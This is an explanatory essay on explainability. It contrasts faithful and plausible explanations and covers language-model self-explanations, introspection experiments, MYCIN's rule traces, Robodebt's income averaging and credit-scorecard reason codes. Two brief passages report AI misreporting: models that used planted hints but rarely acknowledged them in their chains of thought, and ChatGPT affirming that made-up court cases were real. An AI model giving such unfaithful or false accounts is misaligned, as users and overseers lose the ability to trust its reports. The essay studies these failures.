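# Post-hoc explanations and traceable logic: the limits of explainability for language models

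## What it means to explain a decision

Explainability is the study of how people can find out why a computer system produced its output. It dates back to about the 1970s, when expert systems gave advice by applying written rules. It has since moved into law, as banks, employers and public agencies have come to use software to make decisions about people. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, changed the problem because anyone can ask them why they gave an answer and get a well-written reason within seconds. It is much harder to establish whether that reason has anything to do with how the model produced the answer.

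Suppose a bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns 3,000 euros a month and already pays 1,350 euros a month towards other debts. The bank's letter gives one reason, that her debts are too high for her income. A rule, a calculation or a language model could have produced that sentence, and she cannot tell which from the wording.

If the bank uses written rules, one may be to refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40 percent of income. The program calculated 45 percent for this applicant, applied the rule and logged both steps, and the bank copied them into the letter. Such a log is a trace, a record of the steps a program actually executed to reach its output.

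A bank without such a rule may use a formula. Its statisticians have fitted a weight to each fact about an applicant, and a program multiplies each fact by its weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a cut-off. Anyone with the weights can verify that her debts lowered the total more than anything else did. With a dozen weights, this is an interpretable model, one simple enough that a person can follow how it turns inputs into an output. Nobody can follow the arithmetic of a neural network with millions of weights, so the bank would need a second program to estimate which facts mattered. That estimate is a post-hoc explanation, an account produced after the decision by a process other than the one that made it.

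Alternatively, the bank may have given her file to a language model, which output "refuse", and a clerk then typed "why?". In that case, the sentence about her debts is a self-explanation, which is a language model's own answer to why it gave an output. It is also post-hoc, because the model produced the reason in a different run from the one that produced the decision.

### Faithful and plausible

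In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for conflating two qualities of an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the decision, and plausible if people find it convincing. The loan letter could therefore be both, only faithful, only plausible, or neither.

| | Plausible | Not plausible |
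| --- | --- | --- |
| **Faithful** | The program refused because debt payments exceeded 40 percent of income, and the bank gives that reason. | The program took off points because she applied at three in the morning, and the bank gives that reason. |
| **Unfaithful** | The program took off points for the hour, and the bank writes that she has not been in her job long enough. | The program took off points for the hour, and the bank sends her a copy of her application with random commas highlighted as the grounds. |

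The faithful letter is more useful to her than the smooth, unfaithful one, even though it sounds odd, because she can contest a penalty for applying at night, while two more years in the same job will not help her. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, since it gives the judge no reason to look further.

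The highlighted commas come from a thought experiment in the same paper, about a tool that explains a model's outputs by colouring the words that supposedly mattered. The tool colours random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would work better with this tool than without it, because the silly-looking explanations would lead them to distrust the wrong answers, even though the colours reflect nothing that the model computed. An explanation's usefulness is therefore no evidence that it is faithful, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats utility as a separate measure. Asking people to rate faithfulness does not work either, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

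Plausibility also depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a layperson while a doctor spots its flawed reasoning.

A simple form does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody still has to verify. Their example is attention, a set of numbers inside a language model that determine how much each earlier word contributes to a calculation. Researchers had read these numbers as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on that reading. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the process, so every method fails if the standard is perfection. It is more useful to judge whether an explanation is faithful enough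 to rely on for a particular kind of case.

### How a language model produces an answer

Krishnamurthy (2026), in *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, sets out the whole procedure in equations. The program cuts the text into tokens, which are mostly longer than a letter and shorter than a word and come from a fixed vocabulary of typically 50,000 to 100,000. It replaces each token with a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Meta's Llama 3) and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list for every token from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it, using attention to set how much each one counts. These lists are the model's internal states.

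From the last layer's state for the last token, the program computes a score z for every entry in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ), with the sum running over all entries j

Here τ is the temperature, which the user sets. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure.

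Suppose that after the woman's file only three tokens have any real chance: "refuse" with a score of 2, "approve" with 1 and "refer" with 0. At a temperature of 1, "refuse" gets a probability of about 67 percent, "approve" 24 and "refer" 9. At a temperature of 0.5, "refuse" rises to about 87 percent. So at a temperature of 1, roughly one in four applicants with exactly her file would get the loan, and a full account of her refusal would have to mention the random draw. If the draw had produced "approve", the model would presumably have answered the clerk's "why?" with reasons for approving. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the same model with the same input can give different outputs on different runs, and different self-explanations with them.

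A bank could log all of these calculations. The log would be a genuine trace, but it would be useless to her because it would consist of billions of multiplications, none labelled "debt" or "income". This is the basic difference from the rule program, whose executed steps happen to be readable as reasons.

### What happens when someone asks why

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, points out that when a user asks for an explanation, the program runs the model again and predicts tokens as before. He describes the results as "samples from the space of texts with the shape of justifications". OpenAI's developer documentation supports his account of how the program runs. It describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless", and a conversation continues only because the earlier turns go in again as input. When the clerk asks for a reason, the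 model therefore receives one long text, made up of the woman's file, the word "refuse" and the word "why?", and computes a likely continuation.

This run can use the text so far and the internal states computed from it, so Sarkar goes too far in treating the process behind the first answer as out of reach. A token's states depend only on that token and the ones before it, so adding "why?" at the end doesn't change the states for her file. Programs usually store numbers derived from these states for reuse in a key-value cache, which the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes. Whether stored or recomputed, these numbers match the ones the model had when it produced "refuse", if the model and the text are the same.

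Some information does get lost. In Krishnamurthy's equations, each layer takes as input the states of the layer below, so no later step uses the output of the last layer, the list of probabilities or the random draw. The word "refuse" enters the new run as the same token whether its probability was 99 percent or 40 percent, although the lower layers may contain some information about the difference.

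More gets lost with reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought (intermediate text) before the final answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from the time of GPT-5.5, shows a conversation in which the inputs and answers carry over from turn to turn but the chain of thought is discarded. If the user asks "why?" in the next turn, the model answers from a text that lacks the original chain of thought. The states for "refuse" also change, because the program computes them from a different text. OpenAI's later documentation, which covers GPT-6 Astra, describes a setting that passes earlier reasoning on, for models that support it.

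The order of the answer and the explanation also matters. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) compared putting the answer first with putting the explanation first. An explanation that follows the answer cannot have caused it, but one that precedes the answer can influence it, because the model computes the answer from text that includes the explanation. Such an explanation may still omit something that mattered more. The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions models that used hints planted in a prompt but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought.

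A model may not use its earlier states when it gives reasons, even though they are available. Lindsey (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He showed the model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 typically called the word an accident. When Lindsey added the activity pattern for "bread" to the states at the earlier sentence, the model became more likely to claim that it had intended the word. Adding the pattern after the forced reply had no similar effect, so the model's claim depended on states from before that reply. But in the same responses, the model also made up a story about why "bread" had come to mind.

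*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found something similar by replacing the model's stored states for a user's question with those from a more specific question, such as one about haggis. The text of the answer stayed the same, but the model now reported that someone else had written the answer's opening words.

Researchers disagree about how much this shows. In a separate experiment of Lindsey's, the best models noticed and named a planted concept only about 20 percent of the time, and he calls the ability "highly unreliable". In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) doubt that it is introspection at all. They added trials in which the wording of the prompt pushed a model towards a concept, but nothing inside the model was altered. Four openly available models still frequently reported tampering, which suggests that they noticed something odd but could not tell whether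 it came from their internal state or the prompt. Singh and colleagues could not repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude models because outsiders have no access to their internals, so his results for those models stand. But even on his reading, noticing a planted concept one time in five falls far short of reporting which of thirty facts in a loan file tipped the decision.

Training gives little reason to expect a model's stated reasons to describe the computation behind its answers. Krishnamurthy divides training into two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the weights so that the model assigns a high probability to the token that actually came next in a collection of 1 to 20 trillion tokens. In the second stage, they adjust the weights further towards answers that people prefer or that pass an automatic check. As he describes them, neither stage involves checking a stated reason against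 the computation behind the answer. A model trained this way will produce the sort of reason that people give for refusing loans. The reason may well be true, since the model also learned to judge loan files from texts in which debts count against applicants. It would then be true because the stated reason and the decision, both products of the same training, happened to agree.

Plunkett and others, cited by Singh and colleagues, provide a partial counterexample. They trained models to weigh the features of a choice by randomly generated amounts and found that the models could report those amounts accurately. Because the amounts were random, the models could not have learned them from text on the internet. The experimenters acknowledge that the models may have been recalling stored knowledge about themselves rather than observing a decision as it happened, but either would be enough for an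 applicant who wants to know what counted against her.

People are not obviously better at explaining their decisions. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people have no more access to their brain's mechanism when they give reasons than a model has to its own computation, and that both kinds of explanation are instead stories about the subject matter. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often invent explanations of their own behaviour. A human loan officer's account of the refusal could therefore be just as unfaithful as a model's. That is a reason to check the officer's account too, but it doesn't make the model's more reliable.

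### How it works, why it decided, whether it was right

Much confusion about "explainable" systems comes from using the word for answers to different questions. One such question is how the system works in general. For language models, the equations above answer that, in a sense completely, but the woman learns nothing about her loan from them.

She wants to know why the system decided her case as it did, and faithfulness applies only to this question. An explanation can be faithful even when the decision was a mistake. If the model misread her monthly payments as 13,500 euros and the stated reason is that she pays 13,500 euros, the explanation is faithful and shows her exactly what to correct. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against scoring explanations by how well they match the answers people consider correct, because wrong outputs need explaining as much as right ones.

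Whether the decision was right is a separate question, and often the one users care about most. Sarkar's example is a program that writes spreadsheet formulas on request. The user needs to understand the formula and can test it without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. A refused loan is harder to check. The bank can recheck the applicant's figures and its own policy, but nobody can observe whether she would have repaid, because she never got the money. Without an outcome to check, people can easily mistake a convincing reason for evidence that the decision was sound.

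Sarkar also recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of them tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. It replied that they were, and that he could find them in Westlaw and LexisNexis, two legal databases. A search in either would have shown that the cases weren't there.

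## MYCIN and Robodebt: rules whose steps can be read back

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University wrote MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. It worked out which organisms were probably responsible and recommended antibiotics. A doctor could ask for its reasons at any point, and it printed the rules it was using. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, who describe this feature in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, expected doctors to accept advice more readily from a program that could justify it.

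Specialists in infectious disease supplied MYCIN's rules, which numbered about 200 by 1975 and nearly 500 by 1978. Under one rule, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), rod-shaped and anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen), there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is *Bacteroides*. The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true).

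### Working backwards from a goal

*The Structure of the MYCIN System*, by van Melle, explains the program's method, backward chaining. MYCIN starts with a goal, such as identifying an organism, then retrieves every rule whose conclusion bears on it and tests those rules' conditions. If a condition depends on a fact the program doesn't have yet, finding that fact becomes a new goal, with its own rules. If those rules don't establish the fact, the program prompts the doctor for it.

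In an example from Scott and colleagues, MYCIN is trying to identify an organism from a blood culture. Rule 003 could help, but it requires the organism's category. Rule 037 could supply the category, but it depends on whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. No rule determines that, so the program asks the doctor in question 15.

Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. The program replies that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It lists three facts already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). It then cites Rule 037, under which these facts, together with an infection caught outside hospital, are "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. The doctor types WHY again and moves one level up the chain,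 to Rule 003 and the goal of identifying the organism.

The HOW command goes in the other direction. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 027, which gave evidence of 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the doctor asks how it established that the organism is gram-negative, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

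The doctor can also follow the certainty factors through the chain. According to Shortliffe, in *Details of the Consultation System*, MYCIN takes the lowest certainty among a rule's conditions as its certainty in all of them together, and treats any condition at 0.2 or below as false. It multiplies the result by the strength of the rule. If the doctor is sure about the stain, the shape and the answer to question 15, the calculation for Rule 037 is:

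min(1, 1, 0.8, 1) × 0.8 = 0.64

The program therefore assigns a certainty of 0.64 to the conclusion that the organism is one of the Enterobacteriaceae. The doctor can see that this figure is below 1 because Rule 027 gave a certainty of only 0.8 that the organism is facultative, and Rule 037 itself has a strength of only 0.8.

When several pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines certainties x and y into x + y(1 − x), so each new piece closes part of the remaining gap to 1. In another example from Scott and colleagues, the doctor had entered *E. coli* as a guess with certainty 0.3. Rule 021 raised that to 0.47, so it contributed about 0.24 (0.3 + 0.24 × 0.7 ≈ 0.47). Two more rules brought the total to 0.55 and then 0.74. MYCIN printed this whole sequence on request, including the doctor's original guess. A doctor who saw only the 0.74 might take it as independent confirmation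 of her guess, even though the guess was part of the calculation.

### Why the answers were faithful

Each MYCIN rule was executable code built from a stock of about 60 standard parts. Every part had an English template, which the program filled in to produce a readable version of the rule. The text a doctor saw after typing WHY was thus a translation of the code the program was running.

MYCIN answered questions about earlier steps using the history tree, a record it built during the consultation. The tree listed every goal, the rules the program had tried, and the reason for each rule that failed. This trace also allowed the program to explain why something had not happened. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN answered that only Rule 033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus. That rule requires a round organism, and the program had already recorded this one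 as a rod, so it never tried the rule.

The system's design therefore guaranteed that its answers were faithful, so nobody had to test them one by one. The same is true of points-based models such as credit scorecards, if the lender reports the points the program actually added up.

This guarantee had a few gaps. MYCIN could read its own rules but not the code of its rule interpreter, which selected and ran them. The programmers had instead written what they knew about the interpreter into the routines that answered questions. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating those routines, MYCIN could have given a false explanation of why it skipped a rule.

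The value of a trace also depends on the record of the rules it refers to. In Shortliffe's 1976 description of MYCIN, Rule 037 has no condition about hospitals and requires an aerobic organism rather than a facultative one. Anyone reading back an old consultation would need to know which version of Rule 037 the program had used.

### What the rules left out

The more serious limits emerged when Clancey tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules. He reports in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, that his teaching program, GUIDON, could show students any rule but could not tell them why it was correct. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight because the drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contains neither fact. A doctor who knows the reason also knows when to break the rule,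 for instance when the infection might kill the child.

Some conditions in the rules weren't there for medical reasons. Rule 535 links alcoholism to particular bacteria in patients with meningitis, and one of its conditions is that the patient is over 17. The age condition is there only to stop the program from asking whether a small child drinks, and it works only because it comes before the condition about alcoholism. The English version lists both conditions in the same way, so a student could easily conclude that alcoholism has this effect only in adults. The explanation is faithful, because the program did check the patient's age, but it is misleading about why.

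The order of MYCIN's questions was also obscure. Part of it followed a sensible plan to establish first that there was an infection, then what type it was, then whether bacteria had caused it, and finally which ones. But this plan existed only in the order of the rules' conditions, and the program had no way of stating it. The rest of the order followed no plan. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them, so it often considered one thing before another only because the rule had a lower number.

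Clancey could not simply ask the experts for the missing reasons, because physicians very often could not justify rules they believed and followed. Teachers sometimes used a story in place of a reason. Generations of students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited the story, but it still works as a memory aid.

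MYCIN reported its certainty factor of 0.64 correctly, but it is not clear what a doctor should have taken that number to mean. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that the original definition of the factors was inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined them. Clancey adds that the factors often mixed how probable a diagnosis was with how important it was not to miss it.

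To remedy this, Clancey rebuilt the program as NEOMYCIN, with the strategy written out in separate rules. He needed many hours with the original authors to work out what their rules had been for. In an example from *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991), a user asks why it matters whether a patient has been in hospital recently, and NEOMYCIN could reply that it was rounding out the diagnosis by looking into the patient's medical history.

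William Swartout used a system called XPLAIN to supply the missing medical reasons, and applied it to the dosing of digitalis, a heart drug. The developer gave XPLAIN facts about causes and effects in the field and general principles for treatment. A component called the writer generated the advice program from these, so the developer didn't have to write the rules by hand. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981), in *Explanatory Power for Medical Expert Systems*, explain that the writer also left traces that recorded the decisions behind each part of the program. If the program lowered the dose for a patient with high blood calcium, XPLAIN could add that calcium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely.

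This seems to me the most satisfying answer to Clancey's problem, because the stated reason really is why the rule exists.

The trace now covers how the program was written as well as how it ran. But the developer has to set out the causes and principles before the program can give any advice. *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations* (Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues, 1998) observed that developers had not been eager to do this extra work for XPLAIN's successor, since the advice itself did not seem to require it.

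### Explanations rebuilt after the fact

Michael Wick and William Thompson, by contrast, loosened the tie between the explanation and the trace. In *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989) and a longer article in 1992, they proposed treating explanation as a separate problem, to be solved by a separate program. As Barzilay and colleagues describe it, the resulting program, Rex, left the expert system unchanged and ran after it had finished. Rex then used its own knowledge of the field to build a causal chain from the facts of the case to the conclusion.

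Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning, which the expert system followed, from the line of explanation, which the second program constructs. The rebuilt explanation keeps the facts of the case, the conclusion and some of the original steps, but there is no guarantee that the expert system moved from one to the next as described. Wick describes "plausible connections" between these elements, and would even let the explainer substitute a simpler method if the system's own is too complicated for a user. This is a post-hoc explanation, even though the researchers had a complete, readable trace.

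A small program of Clancey's shows why a post-hoc explanation can still be useful. It took MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis and restated their conditions as stages of an infection. For Rule 535, which concerns alcoholism, its explanation was that drinking lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. MYCIN had used neither fact in its calculations, but a student would learn more from this explanation than from the rule itself.

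Wick's main argument is that human experts do the same. They often can't remember how they solved a problem, so they piece an explanation together from what they do remember and what they know from textbooks. He suggests this freedom may be part of why human explanations are so good.

That is convincing if the listener wants to know whether a diagnosis makes medical sense, but much less so if she wants to find a fault in the program. Suppose a typing error made MYCIN conclude *E. coli* from the patient's room number. If the patient also happened to be taking steroids, which make such infections more likely, an explainer could easily link the steroids to *E. coli* and miss the faulty rule, which the trace would have shown immediately. Wick did see some potential for finding errors, because trying to justify a rule might turn up exceptions to it. But this works only when the explainer fails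 to find another plausible argument for the same conclusion.

The idea was contentious at first. Wick recalls heated discussions at workshops in 1988 and 1990 over whether explanation was a primary task in its own right, but most participants at a 1993 workshop supported that view. Barzilay and colleagues objected on practical grounds that the explainer has to repeat much of the expert system's reasoning. In their own program, which recommended security measures for computer systems, the expert system filled in a second, simpler description of the case as it ran, and the explanation was based on that description. The explanation left out the technical detail but kept a link to what the program did.

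A sceptical user of any of these systems could still compare the rebuilt explanation with the trace, but a reader of a language model's self-explanation has no readable trace to compare it with.

### Robodebt: a wrong rule, followed exactly

Clancey worried that students could not learn from rules without their reasons. Australia's Robodebt welfare scheme showed how much harm such a rule can do when a government applies it to hundreds of thousands of people. The scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and was meant to recover overpaid benefits. The Department of Human Services compared the income that people had reported to it each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures did not match, it asked the person to explain the difference, sometimes years later. If she did not reply or could not produce her payslips, the system spread her annual income evenly over the fortnights.

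Take a woman who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while on benefits.

| | Each of the 13 fortnights in work | Each of the 13 fortnights on benefits | Whole year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Actual income** | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| **Income after averaging** | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |

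In a simplified version of the real rates, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. An income of A$1,000 a fortnight would therefore reduce her benefit by A$450, to A$50. The system calculates that the department overpaid her by A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and produces a debt of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

A log of this calculation would accurately record every step: the A$26,000 from the tax record, the division by 26, the comparison with her reports and the multiplication by 13. Even a check of the totals would find no error, because both versions add up to A$26,000.

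The log would not contain the reason for dividing by 26. The division is justified only if a person earned the same amount every fortnight, just as the tetracycline rule is justified only if protecting the child's teeth matters more than giving the drug. Once someone states the assumption of steady earnings, it is obvious that it will be wrong for people one would expect to find in a welfare agency's records, such as casual workers, students with summer jobs and anyone who claimed benefits because their work had stopped.

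It was also wrong in law, because entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. In November 2019, the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the recipients, and the court declared the decision about her debt invalid. In 2021, a judge of the same court said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion in debts from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

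The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry under the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had raised doubts about the legality of averaging as early as 2014, before the scheme began. It also described how officials had previously investigated discrepancies themselves, for example by contacting employers, whereas under Robodebt recipients had to prove that the figures were wrong.

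They had to do this without a proper explanation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, had already criticised the department's letters in 2017 for leaving out important information. The system's steps were simple enough for a schoolchild to follow, but that didn't help people who did not know what they were. MYCIN's users were doctors who could type WHY and reject the advice if they disagreed with the rule, whereas Robodebt recipients got a demand for money and had to guess what had gone wrong.

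The commission recommended that agencies explain in plain language how their automated decisions work and make the underlying rules and algorithms available to independent experts. European and American law already imposes some duties to explain automated refusals. In this case, one faithful sentence might have been enough, because a woman who read "we divided your income for the year by 26" would have known to tell the department the date she lost her job.

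## A credit scorecard: reasons calculated from points

Experts estimated the strengths in MYCIN's rules, such as 0.6 or 0.8, but lenders calculate the points in a credit scorecard from records of past loans. A scorecard is about as transparent as a statistical model can be. It gives an applicant points for each fact about her, such as how long she has been in her job, and the bank lends if the total reaches a cut-off.

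### From past loans to points

Behind a typical scorecard is logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It works with odds. If 16 out of 17 similar borrowers repay, the odds of repayment are 16 to 1. The model treats the natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, as a weighted sum of the facts about the borrower:

ln(odds) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is an input, each w is its weight and b is a constant. A computer chooses the weights and constant that best fit the outcomes of past loans. Adding to the logarithm of the odds multiplies the odds, so a given record of late payments cuts the odds by the same factor whatever else is in the applicant's file.

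Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, build two scorecards this way from a public set of 150,000 borrower records. The work starts with sorting each input into bands. For payments that were 30 to 59 days late, the bands are none, one, and two or more. Each band then gets a number called its weight of evidence:

weight of evidence = ln(band's share of borrowers who repaid / band's share of borrowers who defaulted)

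Borrowers with two or more of these late payments were about 6.7 times as common among defaulters (people who fell more than 90 days behind) as among the rest, so their band gets a value of −1.895. The band for borrowers with no such late payments gets 0.532. The regression uses these values as its inputs.

Log-odds are awkward to read, so lenders convert them to points. The documentation of Toad, a software package for building scorecards, gives the usual formula:

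score = offset + factor × ln(odds), where factor = PDO / ln 2

PDO stands for "points to double the odds". Poretschkin and Naeven set it at 20, so every additional 20 points doubles the odds of repayment, and the factor is 20/0.693, or about 28.9. The points for a band are 28.9 times the input's weight times the band's weight of evidence. The offset only moves the whole scale up or down, and a lender can spread it over the inputs to avoid negative points.

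In Poretschkin and Naeven's hand-built scorecard, a borrower with no late payments of this kind gains 8 points, and one with two or more loses 29. The 37-point gap equals almost two doublings of the odds of repaying, so the first borrower's odds are about 3.6 times the second's if everything else is equal.

The points also depend on choices by whoever builds the scorecard. Poretschkin and Naeven's other scorecard uses bands that an algorithm picked. The two scorecards are almost equally accurate. Given one borrower who repaid and one who defaulted, each ranks the pair correctly about 85 percent of the time. But a borrower with a monthly income of 3,200 loses 5 points for it under the algorithm's bands and 2 under the hand-picked ones.

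### One refusal, two main reasons

Suppose a bank's scorecard has four inputs and the bank approves anyone with at least 120 points. An applicant gets 25 of 40 points for time in her job, 35 of 60 for her record of late payments, 10 of 50 for the share of her credit limit in use and 30 of 45 for the length of her credit history. She is using 80 percent of her limit, and a share between 30 and 70 percent would have earned her 30 points instead of 10. Her total is 100, so the bank refuses the loan. If 20 points double the odds of repaying and an applicant at the cut-off has odds of 16 to 1, hers are 8 to 1. Her estimated risk of default is therefore about 11 percent, and the bank accepts at most about 6 percent.

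The full trace of this decision is 25 + 35 + 10 + 30 = 100, which is less than 120. It doesn't contain a main reason, because all four numbers went into the total in the same way. To single one out, the bank has to compare her points with another set, such as the maximum for each input or the average among applicants who only just passed.

| | Her points | Maximum | Points lost from maximum | Average of those who just passed | Difference from that average |
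| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Time in job** | 25 | 40 | 15 | 22 | 3 above |
| **Late payments** | 35 | 60 | 25 | 55 | 20 below |
| **Share of credit limit in use** | 10 | 50 | 40 | 22 | 12 below |
| **Length of credit history** | 30 | 45 | 15 | 23 | 7 above |
| **Total** | 100 | 195 | 95 | 122 | 22 below |

When we compare her points with the maximum, her main reason is credit use, followed by late payments. The order reverses when we compare her with applicants who just passed, because they also do badly on credit use, averaging 22 points out of 50, but almost all of them pay on time.

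Measuring from the maximum also puts time in job and length of credit history in a tie for third place. A bank that used this method and gave four reasons would tell her that her time in job had counted against her, even though she scores higher on it than the typical approved applicant.

Both rankings are correct, because she lost the most points on credit use and fell furthest behind the successful applicants on late payments. But if the bank writes only "main reason: late payments", she can't tell which of these claims it is making. Strictly speaking, both rankings are post-hoc explanations, because each comes from a separate subtraction after the decision.

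That separate step can go wrong even when the scorecard is right. SAS's *Problem Note 51072* describes a fault in the company's scorecard software that could mistakenly add inputs to the list of adverse reasons or leave them off. The software gave no warning, but users could find the mistakes by comparing each applicant's points with the chosen reference value.

### Choosing the comparison

Companies that sell general credit scores explain their reasons as shortfalls from the maximum. VantageScore's *Did You Know* (2018) says that someone with 825 out of 850 points still gets reasons, such as having opened an account too recently, to account for the missing 25 points. myFICO's *What Are Credit Score Reason Codes?* tells people with very high scores that a negative reason generally means they are just short of the maximum on something.

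This is a sensible answer to "why isn't my score higher?", but a refused applicant wants to know why she didn't get the loan. VantageScore points out that a lender may have refused someone for a reason outside the score, such as a short time in her job, and the letter will still list the reasons for the score. Those reasons would be a faithful account of the score but wouldn't explain the refusal.

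Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for comparing a refused applicant with a profile close to the pass mark, because a refusal notice has to explain why the bank refused rather than approved her and should show her where she fell short of qualifying. They contrast this with a published illustration by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, who used a profile that was better than three quarters of applicants on every input. For American refusal notices, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* accepts a comparison with the average of applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, a comparison with the average of all applicants, or any method with substantially similar results.

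Shanklin and colleagues have the better argument, but "applicants who just passed" can still mean different groups. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated refusals by a more complex model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They compared each refused applicant with a random sample of people who had just passed, and separately with those who had just passed and whose files the model treated as most similar to hers. Switching groups changed the leading reason for 32 percent of applicants. The model's errors had a smaller effect. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula, which they knew because they had invented it, changed the leading reason for only about 7 percent.

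In the most extreme case, the applicant had a recent serious late payment and was using 53 percent of her credit limit. The random group also used 53 percent on average, so credit use hardly counted against her and the late payment explained the whole gap. Everyone in the similar group had paid late at some point, but they used only 27 percent of their limits, so credit use became the main reason.

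Neither ranking necessarily tells an applicant what to do next. The applicant in the worked example would gain 20 points and reach exactly 120 if she paid her balance down to 70 percent of her limit. She could also reach 120 by matching the successful applicants on late payments, but old late payments may take years to lose their effect. The comparison that better explains the refusal ranks her balance second, even though it is the problem she can fix fastest.

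### What the points do not reveal

A scorecard's weights reflect correlations in past data. Suppose people who stay in their jobs default less often mainly because they work in stable industries. The applicant would then gain points by staying two more years at a failing company, but she would be no more likely to repay. Even if the bank correctly told her that her short time in the job lowered her score, she would be wrong to conclude that staying longer would make her a safer borrower.

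The past data are also incomplete, because a lender normally sees outcomes only for the loans it made. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, an earlier policy had approved 69 percent of applicants. Of those approved, 3.3 percent defaulted, compared with 8.7 percent of all applicants. If the earlier policy turned away most heavy users of credit, the few it accepted may not be typical, but the effect of credit use in the new scorecard is estimated largely from them.

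Inputs that carry the same information share its weight. If late payments of 30 to 59 days were the only input in Poretschkin and Naeven's hand-built scorecard, their weight would be exactly 1. The published points imply a weight of only about 0.5, presumably in large part because the scorecard also counts longer delays, which tend to happen to the same people. Sudjianto and Burakov describe the extreme case, in which two identical records show the same missed payment. Removing either record loses no information, so each looks worthless when judged separately, although the missed payment is informative.

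This sharing can change the reasons without changing the decision. Suppose the bank replaces late payments with two inputs, how many there were and how recent they are, and each accounts for half of the applicant's 20-point shortfall against those who just passed. Her total is still 100, but each input is now only 10 points below the average, so credit use, at 12 below, becomes the main reason. When a list names every input separately, one problem can also appear as several reasons. According to myFICO, a single missed payment can produce separate reasons for how recent it was, how severe it was and how many accounts it affected.

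Points also don't show what an input stands in for. American rules forbid lenders to use race, sex or religion as an input to a scorecard, and Poretschkin and Naeven left out age on ethical grounds. But in the worked example, the length of an applicant's credit history partly reveals her age, since a 22-year-old can't have borrowed for 20 years. *Closed-Loop View of the Regulation of AI* (2022) describes a simple scorecard that would give lower scores to racial groups with generally lower incomes. If a bank using such a scorecard gave "income" as its reason, the reason would be faithful, but a reader of the letter would see no connection to race. Finding the pattern takes data on how different groups score, which a single applicant doesn't have.

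### Trees and additive models

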